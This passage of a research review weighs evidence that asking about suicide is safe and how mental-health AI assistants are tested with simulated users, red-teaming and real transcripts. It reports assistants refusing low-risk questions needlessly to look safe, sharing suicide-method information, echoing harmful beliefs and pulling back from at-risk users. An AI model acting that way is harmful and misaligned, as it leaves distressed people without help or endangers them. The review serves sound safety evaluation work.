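| Suicidal thoughts | Small fall (4 samples, 3,699 people) | No effect (7 samples, 7,398 people) |
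| Distress | Small fall after interviews, no change after surveys (10 samples, 5,562 people) | No increase (6 samples, 3,430 people) |
| Suicide attempts | No samples | Fewer attempts among exposed people (4 samples, 5,261 people) |

The fall in suicidal thoughts appears only in the before-and-after comparisons. Recovery over time would produce the same pattern, so the g of −0.13 is weak evidence that the questions help. The seven samples with a comparison group are much better evidence that the questions do no harm on average. Blades and colleagues found that adolescents' suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much as adults', but the National Elf Service notes that this result comes from one sample of 89 adolescents.

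The odds ratio comes from comparisons between groups, so recovery can't explain it. But Blades and colleagues counted information and discussion about suicide as exposure, along with questions, so some of the benefit may come from suicide prevention programs. Participants reported their own attempts, so the figure may also miss people who dropped out or died.

The reviews searched overlapping years for the same small group of studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. Every study in the meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues had ethics approval, and most of them probably had safeguards for participants in danger. The results therefore apply to asking about suicide when support is available, and an anonymous survey that offers no help might have different effects. Within these limits, the findings are consistent across very different groups. *Impact of screening for risk of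 suicide*, a randomised trial in London, found that screening did not appear to make primary-care patients with signs of depression feel that life was not worth living. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* followed 194 children aged 8 to 12 through a year of repeated screening and found no associated increase in suicidal thoughts. An ethics board that rejects a study merely because it asks about suicide goes against the evidence.

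### Repeated surveys on participants' phones

Most of this research concerns only a few questionnaires or interviews, whereas a field trial of an AI assistant may involve asking people about suicidal thoughts every day for weeks. The closest evidence comes from ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone or other handheld device prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment.

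*Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that used repeated surveys to measure suicidal thoughts. The typical study sent participants five prompts a day for 14 days. The review found no evidence that mood or suicidal thoughts systematically worsened as the surveys went on.

Figures for suicide attempts are harder to interpret. Only ten of the studies reported whether any participants had attempted suicide. Among 237 adults with current suicidal thoughts, 3% made an attempt within two weeks. In three groups of adolescents who had recently left hospital, between 6% and 9% did so within 28 days. The reviewers compare these figures with a rate of 13% to 20% over a year in similar high-risk populations, but the rates in the studies would be far higher than that if scaled up to a year. The most likely explanation is that researchers recruited people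 at an especially dangerous time, but without a comparison group, nobody can rule out that the surveys contributed.

In *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?* (2015), Law, Furr and colleagues randomly assigned 282 adults, many with borderline personality disorder, to two weeks of surveys on handheld computers, with or without questions about suicide. They found little evidence that the suicide questions led to suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A few effects reached or approached statistical significance, but these were temporary and not robust. Law and colleagues still advise researchers to tell participants about possible risks, because the possible outcomes are so serious.

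Two other studies found that suicidal thoughts declined during the surveys. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 83 outpatients in China three times a day and found a slight decline. But psychiatrists had excluded anyone who needed immediate intensive care, and the research team contacted participants within 15 minutes of a worrying daytime answer. The calls may have helped more than the surveys did. In *Participation in a daily diary study about suicide ideation*, the suicidal thoughts of 72 adults declined over ten days of surveys and then increased during follow-up. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the surveys had been helping. If they were right, some participants may lose something that helps them when a study ends, and researchers would need to plan for that.

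### What participants say about the surveys

In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent four surveys a day for three weeks to 82 adults who had recently had active suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Participants' ratings showed no upward or downward trend in suicidal thoughts. But in a feedback questionnaire afterwards, 22% said the surveys had worsened their mood, 18% that the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts, and 10% that the surveys had made such thoughts worse. Another 22% said their mood had improved, and 69% described the experience as positive overall.

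The people who reported bad effects tended to be those researchers would worry about most. Participants with post-traumatic stress disorder or more traits of borderline personality disorder were more likely to say the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts. Those with more severe depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts at the start were more likely to say their suicidal thoughts had worsened.

Only 57 of the 82 participants answered the question about triggered thoughts, and ten of them said yes. The share in the whole group could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else had this reaction, to 43%, if everyone who didn't answer had it. The participants were also looking back after a week or two, and people with depression tend to remember bad experiences more readily than good ones. Kivelä and colleagues suggest that some participants had just become more aware of thoughts they already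 had. Everyone who completed the feedback questionnaire went on to a year-long second phase, which suggests that they found the bad effects tolerable.

Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people in Germany about their reactions to repeated surveys. All had recently left a psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt or crisis. They received four surveys a day for about three weeks, then four a day on two days a week for 26 weeks, up to 304 in total.

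Some interviewees said that the surveys had occasionally intensified their suicidal thoughts, particularly when those thoughts were already strong. Others said that a survey had started such thoughts, and one recalled times "where I hadn't been thinking about suicide beforehand." These effects lasted a few hours. Other interviewees noticed no change, or found that the surveys helped them put a bad moment in perspective. Three of the 16 had attempted suicide during the study, but no interviewee said that the surveys had influenced suicidal plans, preparations or attempts.

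The sample was small and probably healthier than the full group. The researchers reached only 27 of the 76 people whose participation ended during the interview period, and they suspect that those they did not reach were worse off. Interviewees who had skipped many surveys were also more likely to report bad effects. Any study that measures safety through surveys may therefore miss harm, because the people who react badly may be the ones who stop answering.

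### How an unchanged average can hide harm

The averages and the interviews are consistent, because an average can stay level while some people get worse and others get better. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, who rated their suicidality at the beginning and end of each assessment session. It rose in 125 of the 764 sessions (16.4%) and fell in 134 (17.5%). The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, but 44 of the women felt more suicidal after at least one session.

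The timing of the surveys can also hide a reaction. Each survey records how a person feels when the prompt arrives, before the questions have had any effect, so a reaction shows up in the data only if it lasts until the next survey. In the German study, the next survey came at least two hours later, and often much later. If a participant feels worse for an hour after every survey and then recovers, the ratings could stay flat for three weeks. Most analyses also test for a steady rise over the whole study, so they would miss brief reactions that occur only on bad days, which is how the German interviewees described theirs.

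A third problem is that many researchers don't ask about harm or don't publish what they find. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* reviewed 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder and found that only 15 reported adverse events. The pooled rates were low, at 4% for added burden or stress and 2% for worse mood. But these rates come from the few studies that reported such events, and the rates in the other 62 are unknown.

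A few hours of stronger suicidal thoughts matter to someone who has just left hospital after an attempt, but there is little sign that repeated surveys cause lasting deterioration. Researchers can reasonably use these surveys with people at high risk, provided that participants know the surveys may temporarily strengthen suicidal thoughts in some people and can pause or stop.

### Distress in trauma research

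Research on trauma is a useful comparison because its participants often describe the worst events of their lives. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* (Klein, Golub and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distress from taking part. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 4.3% to 50%. Most participants still found the research worthwhile and meaningful.

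Trauma research seems much more upsetting than suicide research partly because researchers measured distress differently in the two fields. The 25% is the share of people who said that trauma research had upset them, while the suicide reviews mostly compared average scores and found no average increase in distress. The nearest equivalent in suicide research is the 22% of participants in the study by Kivelä and colleagues who said that their mood had worsened.

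People can find a study upsetting and still be glad they took part. Omerov, Steineck and colleagues (2013), in *The ethics of doing nothing*, surveyed 666 parents who had lost a child to suicide and 377 who had not lost a child. Seventy of the bereaved parents (11%) said the questions had affected them negatively, mostly through painful memories and sadness. But 94% of all the parents found the study valuable, and only two of the 1,043, one of them bereaved, expected the negative effects to last.

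Interviews with people who have been suicidal show a similar pattern. Dazzi and colleagues describe four studies in which 63 people with a history of self-harm or suicidality rated their emotional state before and after an interview. It improved for 36 and worsened for 14. Most of those 14 said the interview had reminded them of past or current difficulties or made them feel ashamed, and several expected the feeling to pass. In *Male prisoners' experiences of taking part in research about suicide and violence*, participants mostly chose positive words such as "calming" and "enlightening", though some reported negative effects.

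However, participants' gratitude doesn't prove that a study was safe. People who found an interview unbearable are less likely to finish it or fill in a feedback form, and some participants may be reluctant to criticise a researcher who has been kind to them. Klein and colleagues cite a large study in which 94% of participants rated trauma research as more than minimal risk. Participants evidently judge whether research is worthwhile separately from whether it is safe, and ethics boards should do the same.

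### Questions and monitoring in a test of an AI assistant

Someone who helps test an AI assistant may be exposed to questions about suicide, monitoring by researchers, conversation with an assistant that makes mistakes, and deliberate attempts to make the assistant produce something harmful. These carry different risks, so a study showing that one is safe doesn't show that the others are.

The evidence on asking people about suicide applies well to chatbot trials, because the PHQ-9 and the C-SSRS contain much the same questions there as in drug trials. It is less certain that the benefits of being asked also apply. In the meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues, distress fell slightly after interviews but not after surveys, perhaps because part of the relief comes from having a person listen. An online form should do no harm on average, but researchers have little reason to tell an ethics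 board that it benefits participants.

The case is weaker when a language model chooses and words the questions. In the Iranian study of AI psychiatric interviews, about 19% of those who answered reported increased distress, close to the share of people who reported worse mood after phone surveys. This is mildly encouraging, but the Iranian participants had only one interview, and most of them were probably at much lower risk.

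Monitoring changes how people feel and what they are willing to disclose. Some of the German interviewees felt less alone because of the surveys. One took comfort from knowing that "somewhere out there are the people who developed it", though the researchers had told everyone that they would not monitor the answers. Before each of two suicide attempts, one man reported through the app that he was highly suicidal, and nobody was reading his answers at the time. An assistant that replies warmly at any hour could easily give users a stronger impression that someone is watching over them.

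Real monitoring might have led to a phone call before those attempts, but it can also make people hide their thoughts. Another German interviewee said he had hidden his suicidal feelings from his husband, who would have tried to stop him. Two patients in Chen and colleagues' study felt watched and worried that others would find out about the study. Kivelä and colleagues warn that participants who expect someone to intervene may understate their suicidal thoughts or stop answering when those thoughts are severe. In a chatbot trial, participants who know that researchers read the transcripts may also hold back. The assistant would face fewer difficult conversations than it does in ordinary use, so it would look safer than it is.

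### Talking with an assistant that makes mistakes

None of the reviews of suicide research covered studies of conversations with an AI assistant, so their results offer limited reassurance about assistants, even though an assistant also gets people to talk about suicide. The studies tested exposure to material that researchers had prepared, and in most of them the researchers knew in advance what each participant would read or hear. Thousands of people have now answered similar questions, so evidence about those questions accumulates across studies. An assistant writes something new for each user, so the results of one study of an assistant are a weaker guide to the next.

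The more important difference is that an assistant replies. If someone answers "I want to kill myself" on a questionnaire, the next item simply follows. An assistant may respond with sympathy and a helpline number, change the subject, or agree that the person's situation is hopeless. In *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016) pointed out that there was considerable evidence on what clinicians should assess, but little on how they should ask or respond to reduce distress. Research on questionnaires can't provide that missing evidence.

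Gould suggested that students with depression may have felt relief at being asked about thoughts they were afraid to mention. If such relief explains any benefit, the benefit probably depends on a decent response. Someone who finally tells an assistant about a suicide plan and gets a cold or muddled reply may conclude that telling anyone is pointless. Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback from software can hurt. In *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder*, a synthesis of interview studies, some participants said mood monitoring had worsened their mood or anxiety, often because they felt the software was giving them negative feedback or because they had to keep recording that they were doing badly.

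An assistant may also introduce material that a researcher would leave out. The National Elf Service notes that the meta-analysis left open how discussing suicide methods affects people. A standard questionnaire might ask whether someone has thought of a method, but it doesn't supply one. An assistant can describe a method if its safeguards fail, and evidence about questionnaires doesn't cover that risk.

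Conversation can help suicidal people, and some of the studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed involved real conversations. In one, 101 adolescents who called a telephone counselling service because they were suicidal felt less sad, hopeless and agitated by the end of the call, and their suicidal urgency had decreased. That study had no comparison group, but a fall within a single call is harder to attribute to ordinary recovery than a fall over several weeks. An assistant that responded as well as a good counsellor might have similar effects. But the counselling results depend on the counsellors' skill, so showing that an assistant helps would require trials that measure what happens to its own users.

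Average results would also be less reassuring for an assistant than for a questionnaire. Suppose 500 people use an assistant for a month. For 490 of them, suicidal thoughts fall by one point on a 38-point scale, while the other ten receive harmful replies and get worse by 20 points. The average still improves by more than half a point. A fixed set of questions limits how bad any one participant's experience is likely to be, but an assistant's worst conversations can be far worse than its typical one, so researchers need to look at them individually.

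### Trying to provoke harmful replies

Researchers who interview suicidal people try to keep upsetting material to a minimum, whereas red-teamers try to make an AI assistant produce dangerous replies, which they then have to read. A red-teamer who has had suicidal thoughts may draw on memories of a real crisis to write convincing messages, so that the harmful reply responds to something close to what they once felt.

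Few studies of how research affects suicidal people involve anything like red-teaming. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* mentions an experiment in which words and images related to self-injury did not appreciably change participants' desire to die. This suggests that many people can tolerate brief exposure to disturbing material. But the researchers chose the material, it was not addressed to participants personally, and nobody had to keep trying to get something worse. Measurements of distress in red-teamers are a better guide to how red-teaming affects people.

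Red-teamers may also have less protection than trial participants, because companies often treat them as workers or advisers. *Evaluating the impact of patient and carer involvement* describes a similar gap in suicide and self-harm research, where people with lived experience help plan and carry out studies. Ethics boards assess risks to participants but don't routinely review the work of these advisers, who may become distressed when they draw on their own experiences. According to the protocol, findings about research participants may not apply to these advisers. A developer that recruits people with a history of suicidal thoughts to attack its assistant therefore can't rely on reviews of suicide research to show that the work is safe, even if each session begins with the same questionnaire.

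## Testing with simulated users and recorded conversations

Research on questionnaires reveals little about how safe an assistant is, so developers have good reason to look for its worst failures before anyone in distress talks to it in a study. They can have a language model play a person in distress (a simulated user) or examine conversations people have already had.

### The case for starting without participants

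If an assistant gives a simulated user information about suicide methods, it would probably give the same information to some real users, and the developer can learn this without hurting anyone. The test is also cheap enough for a developer to repeat after every update. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing one company's model at around $220 in May 2026. People could pretend to be the users instead, but Belli and colleagues object that this is expensive, hard to do at scale and ethically awkward.

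Simulation also allows experiments that no ethics board would approve with patients. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) checked that its test could detect a bad therapist by instructing a chatbot to show no empathy and to tell people with alcohol problems that they were selfish and would never change. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewound conversations to the point where they went wrong, changed one message and let them run again, which is impossible with a real person who has already read the harmful reply.

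The Declaration of Helsinki's preference for less vulnerable participants also supports using simulated users to learn whatever researchers can learn that way. A bad result is a strong reason to postpone a field trial, but a good result is a much weaker reason to proceed, because it only means that researchers found no failure in that particular test.

### Writing personas and running conversations

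VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a good example of a simulated test. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it and published the code. The current version covers only suicide risk.

The first step is to write the personas. Belli and colleagues created 100 of them: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk, who serve as a check for false alarms. Each persona also has an age, a degree of social isolation, recent troubles and a tendency to be open or guarded about suicidal thoughts. The team assigned these traits at random, had language models draft biographical details and sample phrases, and asked clinicians to check the result. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model, because models tend to rely on stereotypes. Random assignment produces many unusual combinations of traits, but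 the resulting group doesn't resemble the people who use assistants.

In the second step, a language model receives a persona and writes the user's messages, and the assistant under test replies, both without a script. The first simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the assistant profusely. The developers then told the simulating model to match the persona's way of writing and to leave once the conversation stopped being useful. Many conversations now end in apparent frustration. The recommended test runs two conversations of up to 30 turns for each persona.

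VERA-MH scores only the assistant's text, not pop-up warnings or procedures for alerting a human, so it may underrate a product that relies on those safeguards.

### Scoring the replies

A second language model then scores each conversation on five dimensions. It answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failures. Once it finds a failure, it gives that dimension a bad rating and moves on to the next dimension. The developer learns which failure caused the rating, but not whether there were others. An early version gave the model the whole scoring guide at once, and nobody could tell why it chose a particular rating.

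The ratings, from best to worst, are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", and "high potential for harm". A conversation with no sign of suicide risk counts as "not relevant".

To check whether these scores can be trusted, Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of their 90 simulated conversations, giving 270 ratings on each dimension. The conversations came from an earlier version of the test, in which ten personas talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table lists some of the clinicians' reasons for giving the worst rating.

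| Dimension | What it asks | Reasons for the worst rating (out of 270 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Does the assistant notice signs of suicide risk? | Overlooked them: 4 |
| Confirms risk | Does it ask directly about suicidal thoughts or safety? | Failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or unsafe: 144 |
| Guides to human care | Does it direct the user to human help? | Named no valid 24-hour crisis service: 41. Ignored obstacles to getting help: 31 |
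| Supportive conversation | Is it warm without reinforcing suicidal thinking? | Judged or blamed the user: 1. Agreed too readily: 1 |
| Follows AI boundaries | Does it respect the limits of what an AI should do? | Diagnosed the user: 27. Shared information about suicide methods: 10 |

The assistants almost always noticed signs of risk, so a test of detection alone would have given them a nearly perfect score. But in more than half of the ratings, the clinicians judged that the assistants had failed to ask about the risk properly.

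### Checking the scorer against clinicians

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 paired ratings, or 17%. Randomly shuffling the ratings would have produced disagreement in about 72% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 17/72, or about 0.77 using the unrounded figures. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings. Alpha was 0.81 between the scoring model and the clinicians' majority view, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 when three other models did the scoring.

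For a safety test, the number of harmful replies that the scorer misses matters more than alpha. In 106 cases, most of the clinicians judged that an assistant's behaviour had high potential for harm. Each of the four scoring models caught between 82 and 90 of these cases and missed at least 15%. The clinicians also disagreed with each other 229 times, and in 63 of those disagreements one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring guide makes such splits more likely, because a different answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

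All six clinicians trained together on the scoring form, and both they and the researchers worked for Spring Health. Weilnhammer and colleagues found much weaker agreement among 27 doctors recruited online, who rated single exchanges from their own test, SIM-VAIL, on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation was 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a doctor and the scoring model. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the model is at least as reliable as another doctor, which is fair, but the doctors' agreement with each other is a low standard. Alpha and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that training and a detailed form produce much of the consensus in VERA-MH.

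Agreement also doesn't show that the scoring guide is right. If clinicians and a model both apply it consistently, they will agree even on a rule that makes no difference to users. Nobody has yet tested whether people who talk to an assistant with high VERA-MH scores end up safer than people who talk to one with low scores.

### How realistic the simulated users are

Clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns, but only 3 for how they communicated. The simulated users' most noticeable fault was that they repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues have since given them a memory of what they have already written, which seems to help.

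The more serious problem is that the simulated users did not reliably disclose as much or as little as intended. Each persona called for low, moderate or high disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from random guessing. Their ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, but when they differed, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the developers had intended. An assistant is most likely to miss people who hint at suicide instead of stating it, and the tested version of VERA-MH could not reliably simulate them. It also had no personas under 18.

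SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better, averaging 4.15 out of 5. But the doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't notice if a user kept repeating the same complaint. Nine people with knowledge of addiction treatment, three of them students, read whole sessions from the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues and rated the patients 3.77. They praised some patients as lifelike and criticised others for melodrama or textbook phrasing.

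It is also unclear what clinicians should compare these conversations with. Belli and colleagues point out that therapists are used to how people talk in therapy sessions, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly. A message that seems abrupt to a therapist may therefore be realistic for a chatbot user.

### Failures that build up during a conversation

SIM-VAIL's simulated users try to provoke a harmful reply while staying in character, whereas VERA-MH's personas simply talk to the assistant. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents. Users sought agreement with a harmful belief, help with a risky plan, reassurance that would let them avoid something they feared, or a dependent relationship with the chatbot, or they tried to play down their symptoms or glorify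 their distress. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users were not allowed to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, so an assistant couldn't pass merely by refusing obvious requests.

Replies were most concerning for users vulnerable to psychosis or mania, and least concerning for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also became more concerning as conversations went on, often without any single reply being shocking. For example, reassurance comforts most people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may need more and more of it, so an assistant that keeps reassuring them can strengthen the compulsion. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop.

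They then tried to interrupt such loops by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies improved for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

The nine chatbots' average scores for concerning behaviour differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. A separate check found that models scored their own replies more leniently than other models scored them, so a test should not rely on a single scorer. All nine chatbots date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. As with any red-teaming, the scores also do not measure how often ordinary users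 would meet such replies.

Steenstra and colleagues saw a similar spiral in simulated therapy with the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personalities. When a simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, the chatbot debated ways out of the mine instead of turning to the patient's feelings. In another exchange, it went along with the patient when they compared themselves to rubbish. The researchers call this co-rumination, which means going over a problem again and again without moving towards a solution. This is a plausible danger for real users, but the simulator may have contributed to it. One evaluator described a session as "two AI just got stuck in a loop with one another", and a person might instead have tired of the metaphor and closed the app.

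An assistant can also fail by discouraging further conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. In each conversation, they disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, rewording a prepared statement for each. They then rated the replies of OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Across 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite further conversation as the disclosures accumulated, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk explicitly. Someone who has just mentioned a suicide attempt could easily take this as rejection.

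The cause of this pattern is less certain. Every message added one risk factor, so the model may have been reacting to the length of the conversation rather than the number of risk factors. A comparison with equally long conversations about something harmless would separate the two explanations. The study also tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

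### When refusing to answer counts as safe

A scoring rule can reward this kind of withdrawal. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a mental health assistant made by Slingshot AI, on several published sets of prompts. One set contains 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. When asked each question 100 times, Ash answered directly 11% of the time and GPT-5 54% of the time. The paper presents this result as part of the evidence that Ash is less likely to produce harmful content.

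But those averages include questions that an assistant ought to answer.

| Clinicians' risk rating of the question | GPT-5, direct answers | Ash, direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0% | 0.2% |
| High | 34% | 0% |
| Medium | 62% | 18% |
| Very low | 100% | 5% |

Ash was clearly more cautious with high-risk questions, which may well protect some users, but there was no meaningful difference on the most dangerous ones. Much of the overall gap comes from questions of medium risk or below. One medium-risk question is a request for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts, who may need a direct and careful answer. An assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score on this measure, so researchers should report the low-risk questions separately and count needless refusals of them as failures.

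### What a simulated user cannot reveal

None of these scores measure what happens to a person. Steenstra and colleagues tried to address this by simulating outcomes as well as conversations. They created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, one for each combination of five types of drinker found in a large US survey and three stages of readiness to change. After every message from the chatbot, the model playing the patient updated ten ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness and craving. Between weekly sessions, a model wrote an account of the patient's week and selected any adverse events that seemed plausible, such as a relapse, leaving therapy or a suicide attempt.

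The researchers planned 720 sessions, with 30 simulated courses of treatment in each of six conditions. Only 369 sessions took place, because a course ended whenever the patient dropped out or died. No patient continued past the first session with the deliberately harmful chatbot, so the longer comparison covers the other five conditions.

| Condition | Simulated adverse events | Simulated suicides |
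|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with almost no instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini with therapy instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 362 | 1 |
| Official booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 |

The therapy instructions for the chatbots covered how to conduct motivational interviewing, an established way of helping people change their drinking, and how to handle a crisis. ChatGPT's patients had more adverse events with these instructions than without them, so developers should test such instructions rather than assume that they help.

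The figures are hard to believe. Across the five conditions, 13 of 150 simulated courses of treatment (nearly 9%) ended in suicide within about four weeks. Robert Litman estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over a couple of years. A government booklet is also unlikely to cause more than twice as much harm as a chatbot. More probably, the model writes a gloomy week for a patient who has had nobody to talk to. The evaluators found the accounts of patients' weeks highly believable, rating them 4.27 out of 5, but that doesn't make the accounts good predictions.

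Steenstra and colleagues argue that human role-players can't reveal whether therapy does harm, because the conversation doesn't really affect them. The same objection applies to a language model playing a patient. When it raises the patient's hopelessness from 4 to 5, it is predicting what such a patient would report, based on what people have written about depression. If most of that writing is wrong about how people respond to a chatbot, the simulation will be wrong too. Its predictions are therefore hypotheses that still need to be tested.

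Researchers face the same difficulty when they study help-seeking. A simulated user can write "I'll call them now", but researchers can't learn from that whether a frightened person would make the call, put it off until morning or feel dismissed.

### Training simulators on real conversations

A simulator can at least be trained to write more like real users. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) found that language models with no special training were too cooperative when they played users. Chatbots made fewer mistakes with these simulated users than with real people, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate a chatbot's safety. The researchers therefore trained a model on up to 160,000 real sessions with the chatbot Ash.

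This made the simulated users more realistic but also more repetitive, and the researchers corrected it with a contest between two models. A detector reads a session and, after each user message, estimates the probability *p* that the user is real. Each message receives a score:

score = ln[*p* after ÷ (1 − *p* after)] − ln[*p* before ÷ (1 − *p* before)]

If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its score is ln(0.25) − ln(1), or about −1.39. The researchers take the two lowest-scoring messages in a session, generate eight alternatives to each, and train the simulator to prefer the alternative that looks most real. They then train a new detector on the improved simulator. They run this cycle three times.

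After the third round, staff members who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before the contest began. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 100 pairs, the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Simulated conversations were still easier to spot when they were long. For the simulator from the second round, a detector was right 54% of the time after one user message and 76% after ten.

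For safety testing, it matters more whether a simulator can predict which chatbots do badly with real people. Zhu and colleagues compared 14 versions of a chatbot. The correlation between their failure rates with simulated and real users was 0.82 for the second-round simulator, against 0.48 when an untrained GPT-4o played the user. With only 14 versions, the true value of the higher correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. The failures were also ones that another language model flagged in the chatbot's messages. This is good evidence that simulation can predict how a transcript will score, but it doesn't show whether either score predicts how users fare.

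The training data came from Ash users who had opted in to research when they signed up. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and New York University's ethics board approved the study. An explicit opt-in is better than relying on terms of service that few people read, but users gave this permission before they had written anything, so they couldn't know what they would later confide. Someone who agrees to "research" may not realize that it could include training a model to imitate how they write when distressed. If a user later changes their mind, a company can delete the transcript but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it. Developers should ask for permission to train simulators separately, and ask again after people have used the assistant for a while.

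The most realistic simulator is trained on conversations from thousands of people who have already used an assistant. It can make the next version safer to test, but it comes too late to protect those people. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a company could use a realistic simulator to train assistants that keep vulnerable people talking instead of helping them.

### Real conversations with a deployed assistant

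Researchers can also read an assistant's conversations with real people instead of simulating users. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with the assistant Ash from September and December 2025. The users had opted in, the transcripts had no identifying details, and New York University's ethics board had approved the work. Four of the six researchers worked for the company that makes Ash.

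The Ash assistant can recommend a crisis service, and separate software scans users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it finds signs of suicide risk or self-harm. To check for risks the software had missed, the researchers had another language model read every conversation four times. When the model flagged a conversation that the software had not, two psychologists reviewed the transcript, and a third settled any disagreement.

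They found no case of suicide risk in which the user went without crisis resources. In three conversations, a user who mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent received no crisis resources. These three were 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the language model had flagged, which implies that it flagged roughly 800.

These numbers are encouraging, but Stamatis and colleagues are right to call them a lower bound. The psychologists never saw conversations that both the scanning software and the language model had missed. In the December batch, they reviewed a conversation only if the model had flagged it in at least three of its four readings, which could have left out more cases. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help. If psychologists read 1,000 of them and found no missed cases, we could be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed cases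 was below 0.3%. That would still allow for nearly 60 among the roughly 19,200 unflagged conversations.

The definition of failure is also narrow. A conversation passed if crisis resources appeared anywhere in it, even if the assistant's own reply was cold or confused. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, so that conversation would have passed.

Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash failed far more often on the published test prompts than in real use, and they argue for relying less on such tests. The comparison isn't fair, because Ash ran in the tests without the scanning software that protects real users. The tests also counted harmful or direct answers, whereas the study of real conversations counted missing crisis resources. Real users probably ask fewer dangerous questions than a test designer, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap that explains.

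Removing identifying details protected users but prevented researchers from asking how they were afterwards. If someone stops writing after a crisis message, they may have called a helpline, gone to sleep, lost interest in the app or died, and the transcript looks the same in each case. To learn more, researchers would need permission to contact people later, which would give the study many of the duties of a field trial. The transcripts also exclude people who refuse to share their conversations. They may be the most private or distrustful users, and nobody knows whether Ash serves them equally well.

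### Logs from families and public posts

When a family releases a chat log after a death, researchers know the outcome, but the person who wrote the messages can't consent. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned of her conversations with ChatGPT only after she died. Her family had strong reasons to make them public, including the chance of preventing other deaths, but no one can know whether she would have agreed. Ethics review offers little protection here, because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person. The log may also contain private details about living friends and relatives, and researchers should ask their permission or remove those passages.

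Such logs can reveal failures that no test designer thought of. Developers can test a newer model by replaying the user's messages to it, but the replay becomes artificial once the model answers differently and the user's next message no longer fits. Living users can also donate logs, consent to their use, and describe what happened next. But volunteers are likely to have had unusually good or bad experiences, and people still in crisis may be the least able to take part.

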